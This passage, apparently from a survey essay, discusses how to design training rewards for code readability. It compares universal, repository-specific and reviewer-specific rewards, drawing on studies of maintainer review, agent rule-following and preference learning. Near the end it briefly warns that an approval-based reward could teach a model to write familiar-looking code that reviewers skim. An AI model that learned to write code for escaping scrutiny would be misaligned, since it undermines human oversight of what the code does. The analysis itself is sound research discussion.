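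- **Formatting** covers spaces, indentation, braces and line length. A program called a formatter can usually fix it automatically.
- **Naming and idiom** cover choices such as `count` or `n`, and a loop or a list comprehension. A tool can easily check that a name is in camelCase, but not that it uses the same word for a customer as the rest of the project.
- **Design habits** cover decisions such as how functions report errors. Spotting a violation may mean reading several files, and the violation can change what the program does.

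A formatter can fix the layout after a model writes the code, so there is little need to reward good layout in training. A project's design conventions are harder to check and probably matter more to readers, who rely on them to guess how code they haven't read will behave.

### The same function in two repositories

Suppose a function looks up a port number in a program's settings, and the number may be missing. In one repository, functions raise exceptions. An exception stops the function and passes an error up to whatever code is prepared to handle it:

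```python
def get_port(settings):
    if "port" not in settings:
        raise ConfigError("port is missing")
    return settings["port"]

connect(get_port(settings))
```

In another repository, functions return an error value, here `None`, and the caller has to check for it:

```python
def get_port(settings):
    if "port" not in settings:
        return None
    return settings["port"]

port = get_port(settings)
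if port is None:
    print("port is missing")
else:
    connect(port)
```

Both versions of `get_port` are short and clear, and a score computed from the function alone gives little basis for preferring either. But swapping them between the repositories would introduce bugs. Callers in the first repository don't check for `None`, so when the port number is missing, they would pass `None` to `connect`, which might cause a confusing failure much later. Callers in the second do check for `None`, but the function would now raise an exception instead, which might reach code that doesn't handle it. Tests in which the port number is present would not catch either bug.

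The swapped function is as easy to read as before, but the code that calls it is now misleading because it looks correct to anyone who knows the project's convention. *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews* (2024) argues more generally that existing measures of understandability can't account for a project's culture and guidelines.

The Linux kernel, which is written in C, has a real version of this problem. Some of its functions return an error code, where 0 means success, and others return a true/false value, where 0 means failure. The code inside `if (start_device())` therefore runs on failure under the first convention and on success under the second. In a patch to the kernel's style guide, Stern called mixing the two "a fertile source of difficult-to-find bugs", because the C compiler can't distinguish them.

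Google advises its programmers against exceptions in C++ for a similar reason, which it describes as practical, not a matter of principle. Most of its existing C++ code isn't prepared to deal with exceptions, so they cause more problems there than in a new project. The same programmers could therefore sensibly make the opposite choice in a new codebase, which is good evidence that the best version of a function can depend on the code around it. This evidence is more about reliability, though, than about how quickly people understand the code.

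### Measuring how well code fits a project

One way to measure fit is to train a language model on a project's existing code, then calculate the average surprisal of the new code:

H = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, wᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability the project's model assigns to it. This average is usually called cross-entropy, as in the review *Natural Language Generation and Understanding of Big Code for AI-Assisted Programming* (2023). A lower H means the new code looks more like the rest of the project.

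As an invented example, suppose a model trained on the exception repository assigns a probability of 1/2 to `raise` after the `if` line and 1/32 to `return`. The surprisal is then 1 bit for `raise` and 5 bits for `return`. If the function has 20 tokens and the other 19 average 2 bits each, its average surprisal is 1.95 bits with `raise` and 2.15 bits with `return`. The choice between them could break a caller, but it changes the average by only 0.2 bits, and an odd variable name could change it by more. Average surprisal is therefore better for detecting habits that affect many tokens, such as formatting and naming, than for detecting a single design decision.

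Code can also be surprising for reasons unrelated to the project, such as a call to a rare library. Subtracting the project model's average from a general model's average removes much of this:

fit = H(general model) − H(project model)

A positive fit means the code is more typical of this project than of code in general. *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) also uses a global and a local model, but adds their entropies together to look for bugs. The sum is high for code unusual everywhere, so the difference between the two entropies is a better measure of convention. Wang and Barr's surprisal features use only general models and the code before each token, so they would miss habits that appear elsewhere in the repository.

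This line of research began in 2012, when Hindle and colleagues showed in *On the Naturalness of Software* that code is repetitive enough for simple statistical models to predict. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) suggests that programmers keep to a repetitive, idiomatic style to make code easier to read. If this hypothesis is right, conventions exist partly for readers' benefit. In 2014 Allamanis and colleagues built NATURALIZE, which learns a project's naming and formatting conventions from its code.

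Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, used language models to measure how similar proposed changes were to the existing code of the projects that received them. Rejected changes were significantly less similar than accepted ones, and reviewers tended to examine the less similar changes more thoroughly. Contributors' code also became more like the project's as they gained experience.

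That last finding allows another explanation for the first. Newcomers know less about the project, so their changes may be both less conventional and more often wrong. Maintainers could then reject unconventional code more often even if they didn't care about convention.

High surprisal can also be a sign of a bug. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) found that inspecting the most surprising lines caught about as many bugs for the same effort as using tools such as FindBugs. A reward for low surprisal might therefore discourage some bugs as well as unfamiliar style. But it would also discourage code that is surprising because it does something new to the project.

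### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a more direct test of whether AI-written code meets maintainers' standards. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands) fix real problems in open-source Python projects and automated tests check the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a repository), most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

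The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR treated this as the best score anyone could expect and divided the AI approval rates by it, so an approval rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. The AI models' scores were about 35 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests before this correction, and still about 24 points lower after it.

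The 68 percent approval rate is a reason to be cautious about training a model to satisfy one maintainer. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes about 90 percent of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over details that another maintainer, or the same one on another day, might have accepted. With only 47 changes, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 80 percent.

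Only some rejections were about convention. The maintainers gave a reason for each one, and METR separated three main types:

- The change didn't solve the problem.
- The change broke other code.
- The change had poor code quality, such as unnecessary length or a failure to follow the project's standards.

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that changes that would have failed the tests now passed them and failed only on code quality. From Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. Writing code that works and writing code a maintainer wants therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

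The code-quality category is too broad to show how much project conventions matter. It includes both departures from local standards, which matter only in that project, and needlessly long code, which would annoy maintainers almost anywhere. The agents also had one attempt each and no chance to respond to feedback, and all the models date from 2024 or 2025.

### Teaching agents a repository's rules

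If agents break conventions because they don't know them, giving them the rules should help. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a system that finds a repository's rules before an agent starts work. It records each rule with the files it covers, the conditions under which it applies and any exceptions.

RepoNorm takes explicit rules from sources such as contribution guides and configuration files. It infers unwritten ones by proposing a pattern and looking for counterexamples. For example, in Jinja, a Python library for filling in text templates, several functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. RepoNorm first proposed that every function that reduces a list to one value does this. But `sum` normally returns 0 for an empty list and `join` returns an empty string, so RepoNorm narrowed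 the rule to functions that pick one item from the list, such as `first` and `max`. RepoNorm checks each rule against the current code, and against the project's history where necessary, before giving it to the agent.

The researchers tested three inexpensive models on 121 tasks from six fairly small Python repositories. They separated "contribution" rules, which cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and type annotations, from rules about how the code behaves. The table shows the average share of applicable rules that agents followed.

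| Model | Contribution rules, without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm | Behaviour rules, without RepoNorm | With RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 90.3% |

RepoNorm improved compliance with contribution rules by 8 to 15 percentage points, but had no clear effect on compliance with behaviour rules, which the agents mostly followed already. With RepoNorm, the best model passed every test and followed every applicable rule on only 10 of the 121 tasks, compared with 4 without it. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

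RepoNorm also missed many rules. The rules it accepted fully covered only 22 percent of those the researchers had identified as relevant to the tasks, though 86 percent of a sample of 300 accepted rules were correct in every detail. When another AI model reviewed the doubtful candidates and accepted more of them, full coverage rose to 53 percent and accuracy fell to 75 percent. A reward built on such rules would involve the same trade-off between missing real conventions and enforcing false ones.

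Many of these rules also have little to do with readability. In one task, an agent's change to Jinja passed all 171 functional checks but left out a required changelog entry. The entry would help people see what changed in a release, but it wouldn't make the code easier to read.

The same problem affects SWE-CC, a larger benchmark that Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* They turned the contributor documentation of 12 projects into 823 mandatory rules, each with a small program to check it, and ran four models as agents on 500 tasks. They gave the agents either the location of the documents or a file listing all the rules. The agents broke 43.1 percent of the rules that applied. The table shows results for six of the eight types of rule from OpenHands, one of the two agent frameworks tested.

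| Type of rule | Share of the 823 rules | Followed when agents had to find the rules | Followed with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 20% | 84% | 86% |
| Tests and test style | 19% | 71% | 75% |
| Documentation | 27% | 62% | 63% |
| Git and commit conventions | 5% | 63% | 90% |
| Pull request and release details | 7% | 40% | 59% |
| Use of AI | 4% | 21% | 31% |

The agents followed most style rules, even though in runs without the list they retrieved documentation only about 13 percent of the time. They must have picked up most of these habits from their training or from the code around the change. The list barely improved their style but helped much more with commit conventions, some of which are arbitrary. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages, while Flask prohibits one.

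This suggests that the style rules in these projects are mostly close to general practice, which gives some support to a universal standard. Dang and colleagues instead emphasise that only 12 of the 823 rules resemble a rule in another project. But they measured resemblance by shared words, so they would have missed many cases where two projects word the same rule differently. The 43.1 percent is also approximate, since human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the checking programs they sampled.

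Developers can write down a project's rules for coding agents in files such as AGENTS.md. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which agents followed roughly 80 to 86 percent of individual rules, and finds that the wording of a rule changes how often they follow it. This effect varies with the model and the software that runs it, so an agent may fail to follow a rule even when it has the information.

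Some differences are in design habits that a project may never have written down. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that 36 percent of agents' test changes added mocks, or artificial stand-ins for parts of a program, compared with 26 percent of other contributors'. A maintainer who prefers tests that use the real parts might find the agents' tests unhelpful, even if they are neatly written.

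### Style rarely blocks a merge

Studies of ordinary reviews show that unconventional code is less of a barrier to acceptance than METR's results might suggest. Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?*, examined 50,092 pull requests in 117 Java projects. For each changed file, they counted how many of 37 style criteria differed between the versions before and after the change. Pull requests with more inconsistency were slightly less likely to be merged (accepted into the repository) and took slightly longer to close. The criteria covered layout, comments and naming patterns, so the study doesn't show whether maintainers care more about design habits.

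Reviews of AI-written code show a similar pattern. Haider and Zimmermann (2026), in *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code*, used a language model to sort about 19,000 review comments by topic. Style made up 10.6 percent of comments on accepted pull requests and 8.9 percent on rejected ones, while documentation made up 13.0 and 10.1 percent. Reviewers probably bother to polish a change once they've decided it is worth having, since asking for better style doesn't cause acceptance.

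In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) looked for the main reason each of 600 AI-written pull requests had not been merged. In 228 cases, no human had meaningfully engaged with the change. Another 142 duplicated existing work, and 99 failed automated checks. Style was not one of their categories, but some of the failed checks may have been for formatting, and recording only the main reason can leave out smaller complaints.

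These findings are compatible with METR's. Maintainers in METR's study could either accept a change or request revisions, and a request counted as a failure. In an ordinary review, the contributor can shorten the code or rename a variable and resubmit. Breaking a convention may often add a round of review without preventing a merge.

Even if maintainers rejected every unconventional change, that wouldn't prove that convention helps people understand code. They might reject a clear function because its changelog entry is missing, or skim another and accept it because it passes the tests. They also accept code with recognised design problems. Azeem, Shafiq and colleagues, in *Code smells in pull requests*, found warning signs such as overlong methods in 37 percent of accepted pull requests and 44 percent of rejected ones.

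Reviewers may object to a contributor's style because it makes the code hard to understand. Zou and colleagues quote a reviewer who asked a contributor not to use single-letter names because "I have no clue what n means". But the reviewer might well have had the same trouble with `n` in any other project.

### Does consistency itself help readers?

The closest experimental evidence is from a study of repetition within a single function. In *How programmers read regular code*, Jbara and Feitelson tracked the eye movements of 18 students and two lecturers as they worked out what an image-processing function did. Some read a "regular" version that repeated the same code pattern several times, and others read a shorter version without the repetition. One of the regular functions had 53 lines, and its shorter counterpart had 34.

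Readers of the regular versions spent most of their effort on the first few repetitions. After that, their effort fell roughly exponentially, with each repetition taking about the same fraction of the effort of the one before. This helps explain why earlier experiments found long, regular functions no harder to understand than shorter alternatives. It also fits the idea that a familiar pattern saves work, so a function that handles errors like the 50 before it should need less attention.

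However, that goes well beyond what this experiment tested. The repetitions were next to each other, whereas a project's conventions are spread over many files, and readers may have to remember them for months. The participants were also new to the code.

The eye tracking also showed that people looked closely at the early repetitions and sometimes only skimmed the later ones, rather than reading each one faster than the last. If one repetition differs in a small but important way, they may miss it. Hansen and colleagues saw a related problem when experienced programmers wrongly assumed that a program would use its filtered lists. Consistency may make ordinary code easier to read but exceptions easier to misread, which is another reason to follow a convention that everyone else relies on.

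In 2017, Mi, Keung and colleagues planned a more direct test in *Using Eye Tracking Technology to Analyze the Impact of Stylistic Inconsistency*. One group would read several pieces of code with the same layout, while another would read code that switched between layouts. The researchers wrote that there was no conclusive evidence on the question at the time. Their paper has no results, and it covers only layout, which a formatter can already handle.

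A better experiment would use something like the two versions of `get_port`. Half the participants would spend a few days working in the repository that raises exceptions, and half in the one that returns `None`. Everyone would then answer questions about new code in both styles, placed in both repositories. If the surrounding code matters, people should do best when the new code matches it, whichever style they learned. If only familiarity matters, they should do best with the style they learned, wherever it appears. The first result would favour a training reward for matching the repository, and the second a reward for matching the style the reader knows.

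### When the local convention is bad

A convention isn't good just because everyone in a project follows it. Roberto and da Costa point out that many style guides' recommendations aren't based on experiments. The Linux kernel's guide describes coding style as "very personal".

One of the kernel's rules is to leave out the braces around a single statement after an `if`. The risk is easy to see when someone adds a line:

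```c
if (ready)
        log_start();
        start();
```

The indentation suggests that both calls depend on `ready`, but C ignores indentation, so `start()` runs every time. A duplicated line after an `if` without braces caused a well-known security bug in Apple's software. Allamanis and colleagues cite the bug as an example of how formatting can affect reliability. *Recommending Code Understandability Improvements based on Code Reviews* (2021) reports that an experiment has confirmed that leaving out the braces may confuse developers.

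A model trained to match the kernel would learn to leave them out anyway. Average surprisal has the same weakness, because it measures how common something is in a project, not whether it is a good idea. In a repository full of meaningless names, a clear name could raise the surprisal and make the code seem a worse fit.

Whether to follow a bad convention depends partly on how hard it would be to change everywhere. A tool could add missing braces to a whole repository without changing what the code does, so there is little reason to keep a confusing layout just for consistency. But changing how functions report errors means finding and correcting every caller. Until someone does that, it may be safer for new functions to follow the old convention, even if another design would have been clearer from the start.

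## Should a training reward target everyone, the repository or the reviewer?

Developers who train a code-writing model have to decide what the reward for readability depends on. There are three main options:

- **R(code)** gives a piece of code the same reward whoever reads it and whatever project it joins.
- **R(code, repository)** also depends on the project, so a version of `get_port` that returns `None` could earn a high reward in one repository and a low one in another.
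- **R(code, reader)** also depends on a person or a kind of person, such as a particular maintainer or anyone new to the language.

A reward that depends on a stated repository or reader is a conditioned reward.

R(code), a reward that depends only on the code, is the easiest to build because it needs only code samples with ratings, and several such datasets exist. The best argument for it is that we usually don't know who will read a piece of code. A function may still be in use after the reviewer who approved it and the team that maintains it have left, so it makes sense to aim for what readers have in common. But if groups of readers prefer different versions, the reward depends on how many people from each group rated the code.

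### How the choice of raters picks the winner

Suppose a function has three versions, A, B and C. People who work on the project (insiders) rate A 5, B 3 and C 4. Outsiders rate A 2, B 4 and C 4. The table lists these invented ratings.

| Ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Outsiders | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Average if 70% of raters are outsiders | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Average if 40% of raters are outsiders | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

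Between A and B, the mix of raters decides which version has the higher average, as it did with the loop and the comprehension. A model trained on averages from a panel with 70 percent outsiders would learn to write B, and one trained on averages from a panel with 40 percent would learn to write A. The two averages are equal when outsiders make up exactly half of the panel.

Researchers rarely choose their mix of raters deliberately. Buse and Weimer's raters were students at one university, and Dorn's came from an online course and a forum. A reward trained on either dataset reflects that group's balance of opinion, and nobody could tell this from the scores.

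With 70 percent outsiders, giving each group its favourite version would produce an average of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.3. Giving everyone B produces 3.7, which is 0.6 lower. Giving everyone C halves that gap to 0.3. C also scores higher than A and B with either panel, so the best version no longer depends on the panel's make-up.

Shared code usually can't reach an average of 4.3, because a repository stores one version of each function for all its readers. So finding a version like C may be more useful than modelling each group's taste precisely. The short gas-speed function with a comment explaining its symbols might be such a version.

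### Learning from comparisons

Many reward models learn from comparisons instead of ratings. People choose the better of two answers, and training looks for rewards that make those choices as likely as possible under this formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when raters differ in a way the reward model has no information about, such as being insiders or outsiders. It proves that a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from these raters ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others. Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares gives the average rating instead.

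Average ratings and pairwise comparisons can disagree because a comparison records which version someone prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60 percent of raters are insiders who rate A 5 and B 4, and the other 40 percent are outsiders who rate A 1 and B 4. B has the higher average, 4.0 against 3.4. But A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so a reward model trained on them would score A higher, even though insiders only slightly prefer it and outsiders find it very hard to read.

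Siththaranjan and his colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from comparisons alone. The order learned from comparisons does match the order of the average ratings if differences between raters act like random noise that affects every option in the same way. Comparisons are therefore reasonable data if disagreement about readability is mostly error, but riskier if groups of raters have lasting differences in taste.

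The Borda count can also reward dishonesty. Suppose the panel's ratings are those in the table and 45 percent of its members are outsiders, who like B and C equally and so choose between them at random. If everyone is honest, C wins. But if half the insiders pretend to find B clearer than C, the winner is A, the insiders' favourite. Maintainers who knew their choices were training a model would have a reason to do this.

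The researchers propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. Version A's distribution would be wide, with some scores near 5 and others near 2, while C's would be narrow. Developers could then reward code according to the low end of its distribution, which would favour C. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers, not code. An ordinary reward model, trained on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to provoke one. Using the low end of a learned distribution cut this to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

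### What a split vote means

If half a panel chooses version A and half chooses B, the raters may form two groups with lasting tastes, they may all be wavering, or they may all find the versions equally clear and choose one only because the form required an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proved that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, however many the researchers collect. Lasting tastes might justify a reward conditioned on the reviewer, but if the raters find the versions equally clear, either will do.

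Asking the same people again would help, as it does with ratings. The relevant formula is:

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ/2

Here τ measures lasting disagreement, from 0 (none) to 1 (a permanent even split). If two people disagree 50 percent of the time and one person contradicts their own earlier answer 20 percent of the time, τ is 0.6. A "no preference" button would reveal the ties. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data.

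Response times might show how strongly people prefer one option over another. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model each choice as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold, so a stronger preference tends to produce a faster answer. By combining choices with response times, they can estimate a population's average preference even if each anonymous person answers only once. The method worked on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between earlier and later payoffs.

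Response times would be harder to use with code, because much of the time would be spent reading. An outsider who takes longer to read two functions isn't necessarily less sure which one is clearer. The researchers discuss how to adjust for the time people need to take in the options, but with code this time could vary a lot between readers. Even a perfect estimate of a panel's average preference would depend on who was on the panel.

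Other researchers propose accounting for differences in preferences rather than relying only on the average. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends estimating effects within subgroups as well as overall, because a model trained on the average may serve some groups badly. *MiCRo* (2025) models preferences as a mixture of several subpopulations, each with its own reward. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for treating disagreement as a signal and lists expertise and context among its possible causes.

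These proposals work best if the groups have different tastes, and the evidence for that is weak for readability. In the JetBrains survey of 390 programmers, people with similar experience agreed with each other only slightly more than with everyone else. A mixture model might still find groups that nobody thought to look for, but a group it finds could also be noise.

### Where a repository reward could come from

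R(code, repository) relies on a project's code, rules or history, so it needs less information about individual readers. The best argument for it is the `get_port` example, where using the wrong version for a project would introduce bugs no matter who read the code. Its main weakness is that it rewards code for following a project's bad habits as well as its good ones. How serious this is depends partly on which data the reward uses.

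**Checkable rules** are the simplest source of reward. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a weighted sum of rewards, including one for valid syntax and one for avoiding warnings from Ruff, a Python code checker. Others could be added for a particular task. Where possible, they penalized only the tokens that broke a rule, so training could correct them without discouraging the rest of the program. The share of short Python problems the model solved rose from 46 to 65 percent.

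A team could replace Ruff's general rules with its own, which would make this part of the reward specific to the repository. But the researchers reported only whether programs were correct and could run, so their results don't show that the code became more readable. Many conventions are also unwritten, and RepoNorm failed to find most of the relevant rules.

**Accepted changes** contain conventions that nobody has written down. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) describes SWE-RL, a system that scores a repair by its similarity to a reference solution instead of by running tests. If the reference is the change that the project accepted, the reward will favour the project's style, but it will also favour accidental details of that change and penalise different solutions that are just as good. Acceptance is also a noisy signal, since maintainers in METR's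 study approved only 68 percent of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted.

**Review comments** are more informative because they can explain what was wrong. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sphinx*, point out that comments vary widely in relevance and clarity, and often have no clear connection to the code that changed, so they avoided human comments. They had a language model write its own version of a change that a project had already merged, then compare the two. The differences became a checklist, with items such as consistent naming, proper error handling and use of the project's own functions.

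Zhang and colleagues used these checklists to train a model that reviews code. Its reward increased with the number of items it covered, with a penalty for very long reviews, which can cover more items without being more useful. In principle, the same checklists could be used to train a model that writes code, by rewarding it when a reviewer would have nothing to list. But a difference from the merged code isn't always a fault, so this reward would share some of the weaknesses of one based on similarity.

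People may not agree on what a good review is either. When 20 reviewers judged a sample of 30 examples, the reliability of their average was 0.87. If every reviewer judged every example, then by the Spearman-Brown formula the agreement between single reviewers was only about 0.25, similar to that between the nine students who rated Java methods.

### Supplying the conventions as instructions

A team can also give the model an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, when it starts work. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes files that cover a project's architecture, test commands and coding conventions, so that developers don't have to repeat them in every session. Using such a file requires no training, and the team can change a rule in minutes.

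Agents largely follow these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it.

The files had little effect on correctness. Those written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and those written by language models lowered it by 2 percent, but neither effect was statistically significant. The model-written files also raised costs by more than 20 percent. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python repositories, although the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

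Neither study measured readability, and a change can pass its tests while breaking every convention in the project. That instruction files didn't improve correctness is a poor reason to give up on them for style. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend them for conventions that an agent couldn't work out from existing documentation.

The files also become harder to use over time. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) summarises research which found that the files keep growing because developers rarely delete old instructions, and that agents follow instructions less closely as a session goes on. In one collection, 74 percent of instructions gave no reason. An agent that doesn't know a rule's purpose will have trouble recognising exceptions to it.

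An agent can also write its own instructions from a project's history. In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 24 past changes to a repository without seeing the solutions the project had accepted. The model then compared each attempt with the accepted solution and recorded what it learned in a file. Two AI judges compared the work it did on seven later tasks with the file and without it.

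The file seemed to help the agent reuse existing code more than it helped with style. In the one setting that Li and colleagues broke down, the judges preferred the version written with the file on redundancy in 54 percent of comparisons and the version written without it in 41 percent. On code style, they preferred the version with the file in only 27 percent and the version without it in 38 percent, with the rest tied. Seven tasks from one repository are far too few to settle whether an agent will learn a project's style just by studying its history, but the results are a reason to doubt it.

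### One model for many repositories

Developers could train one model to follow whatever conventions it is shown, instead of training a separate model for each repository. In each round, they would pick a repository, show the model some of its code or rules, set it a task and calculate the reward for that repository. The model couldn't do well by always writing the same version of `get_port`, so it would have to learn to use the context.

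This depends on having enough training projects with different styles. If most projects have similar styles, as the results from Dang and colleagues suggest, a model could earn nearly the full reward by learning the common style and ignoring the context. Developers could prevent this by rewriting some repositories to use the opposite convention. They could then give the model the same task in both versions of a repository it had not seen in training, and check whether its code changed to match.

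*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) explores a similar idea for people, namely whether one model can infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. None of the repository studies above trains a code-writing model this way, so for code conventions it is better to treat the idea as a proposal. It also wouldn't solve the problem of bad habits, so the reward would still need a part that doesn't depend on the repository.

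### Rewarding what one reviewer wants

A reader-specific reward, R(code, reader), needs either a record of the reader's decisions or a description of the reader. The best argument for it is that people come to the same code with different knowledge, for example of the libraries it uses. In practice, most of the difficulty is in finding out what the reader needs.

One person's decisions make a small and inconsistent dataset. Vitale and colleagues' personalised model, which had three ratings from each person, did not beat a model that ignored who the rater was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. A maintainer might judge error handling far more carefully than names, so a single estimate of their reliability would be misleading.

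Describing the reader in the prompt requires much less data. *Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* tested this with its benchmark, CoReEval, in which ten language models made more than a million judgements. Some prompts asked the model to judge as a software engineering student, and others as an experienced senior engineer. The average scores were almost identical, at 3.75 and 3.77 out of 5, and equally far from the human ratings.

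This suggests that naming a kind of reader in the prompt was not enough to change how these models judged code. It doesn't show that students and senior engineers agree, because the researchers compared both sets of scores with the same pooled ratings, not with separate ratings from each group.

CoReEval also tested whether models would judge more like people if the prompt listed what developers care about. The general prompts mentioned qualities such as naming, indentation and comments, while the developer-guided prompts listed six criteria from earlier research with developers. For ordinary code, these included nesting, length and whether the goal was clear; for test code, they included clear test names and simple setup.

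| Code | Average error with general prompts | With developer-guided prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All code | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary Java code | 0.967 | 1.012 |
| Java tests | 0.882 | 0.835 |

The errors are in points on a five-point scale. Overall, the guided prompts brought the models no closer to human ratings. They reduced the error slightly for Java tests, perhaps because programmers tend to structure tests in a standard way, and increased it slightly for other Java code. The spread between different models' scores for the same code also grew by about 70 percent. The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes the guided scores as more accurate and more stable.

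The prompts had a much larger effect on the models' explanations. For Python, the share that mentioned nesting rose from 5 to 81 percent. A model can therefore learn to give the reasons developers would give without making the same judgements, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that its score is right. The models tested include GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are now old. In Wang and Barr's tests, the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol agreed with people's rankings of mixed Java, Python and CUDA code far more than CoReEval's models had, but Wang and Barr didn't ask it to judge for different kinds of reader.

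Even a perfect model of what a reviewer likes might be the wrong target. In the experiment by Zid and colleagues, a reward based on developers' opinions would have discouraged lambdas, even though the developers were better at changing them. A reviewer may also approve familiar-looking code quickly because it *seems* clear, so a reward based on approval could teach a model to write code that reviewers don't examine closely.

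Rewarding a model when people correctly answer questions about its code would avoid much of this, but people would have to spend time on every example. The reviewer is also only the first of many readers, so if a model adapts shared code to one reviewer's habits, the next maintainer has to work with them too.

### A layered reward

A training reward could combine the three targets, using each for the decisions it suits best. It would penalise code that almost any reader would find obscure, such as code with misleading names. Among acceptable versions, it would favour those that follow the repository's conventions. Explanations for particular readers would stay outside the code, perhaps in a review tool, so that explanations written for beginners wouldn't clutter the file for experts.

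A simple version of the reward for the code itself is 0 if it fails its tests, and otherwise:

R = 1 − a × max(0, F − r) + b × m

Here r is a single readability score, F is the floor, m measures how well the code fits the repository's conventions, and a and b are weights. Raising r above F does not increase the reward, which removes the incentive to pad code. The reward depends on passing the tests because Masud and colleagues recommend using preference rewards only to choose between correct programs where possible.

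Suppose the floor is 2.5. In the worked example, versions A and B both score above it with either panel, so the choice of panel no longer affects which one wins. A wins if it follows the project's conventions. But A's average would fall below 2.5 if more than 83 percent of the raters were outsiders, so it is safer to set the floor low enough to reject only code that nearly everyone dislikes.

Without the explanation, outsiders still rate A only 2. If the explanation raised their rating to 4, the average with 70 percent outsiders would be 4.3, as high as if each group had its favourite version. If it raised their rating only to 3, the average would be 3.6, and B without an explanation would be a better choice. To beat version C, the explanation would have to raise the outsiders' rating to about 3.6. Since an explanation takes time to read and could be wrong, a version like C is the better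 choice when one exists and fits the project.

Researchers have tested pieces of this design, but none of the studies above tests the whole.

| Layer | Tested | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Common floor | Training on automatic checks; detecting code that researchers made worse on purpose | A readability penalty that stops at a threshold |
| Repository conventions | Giving agents written or inferred rules | Training one code-writing model on rewards that change with the repository |
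| Explanation for a reader | Adding labels that identify algorithms, which improved understanding | Adapting explanations to each reader and rewarding what that reader then understands |

The evidence that a floor can be trained comes from *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, which compared five rewards on four small models. For three of the models, a reward based on Pylint's automatic checks was a better choice overall than one based on running tests, and it cut training time by up to half for some. The study measured only whether the resulting programs were correct, so it shows that such a reward can be used without damaging correctness but doesn't show that it makes code clearer.

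The same study shows that combining layers of reward can make a model perform worse. One of the models, DiffuCoder, writes code by refining a whole draft instead of going from left to right. Training it on the sum of rewards for format, syntax and passing tests lowered its score on a standard set of programming problems from 65 to 49 percent. When the researchers introduced the same rewards one at a time, moving on only after the model had done well enough on the current one, it scored up to 62 percent. Combined rewards worked much better for another model, Qwen2.5-Coder. Developers adding readability and repository conventions to a reward for correctness would therefore have to check that each new layer didn't undo the gains from the others.

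## What does the choice of reader mean for human oversight of AI-written code?

A reward based on one person's judgement teaches a model to write for that person. But human oversight of code, meaning people's ability to find out what it does and to stop or correct it, usually depends on several readers with different questions, some of whom won't open the file for years.

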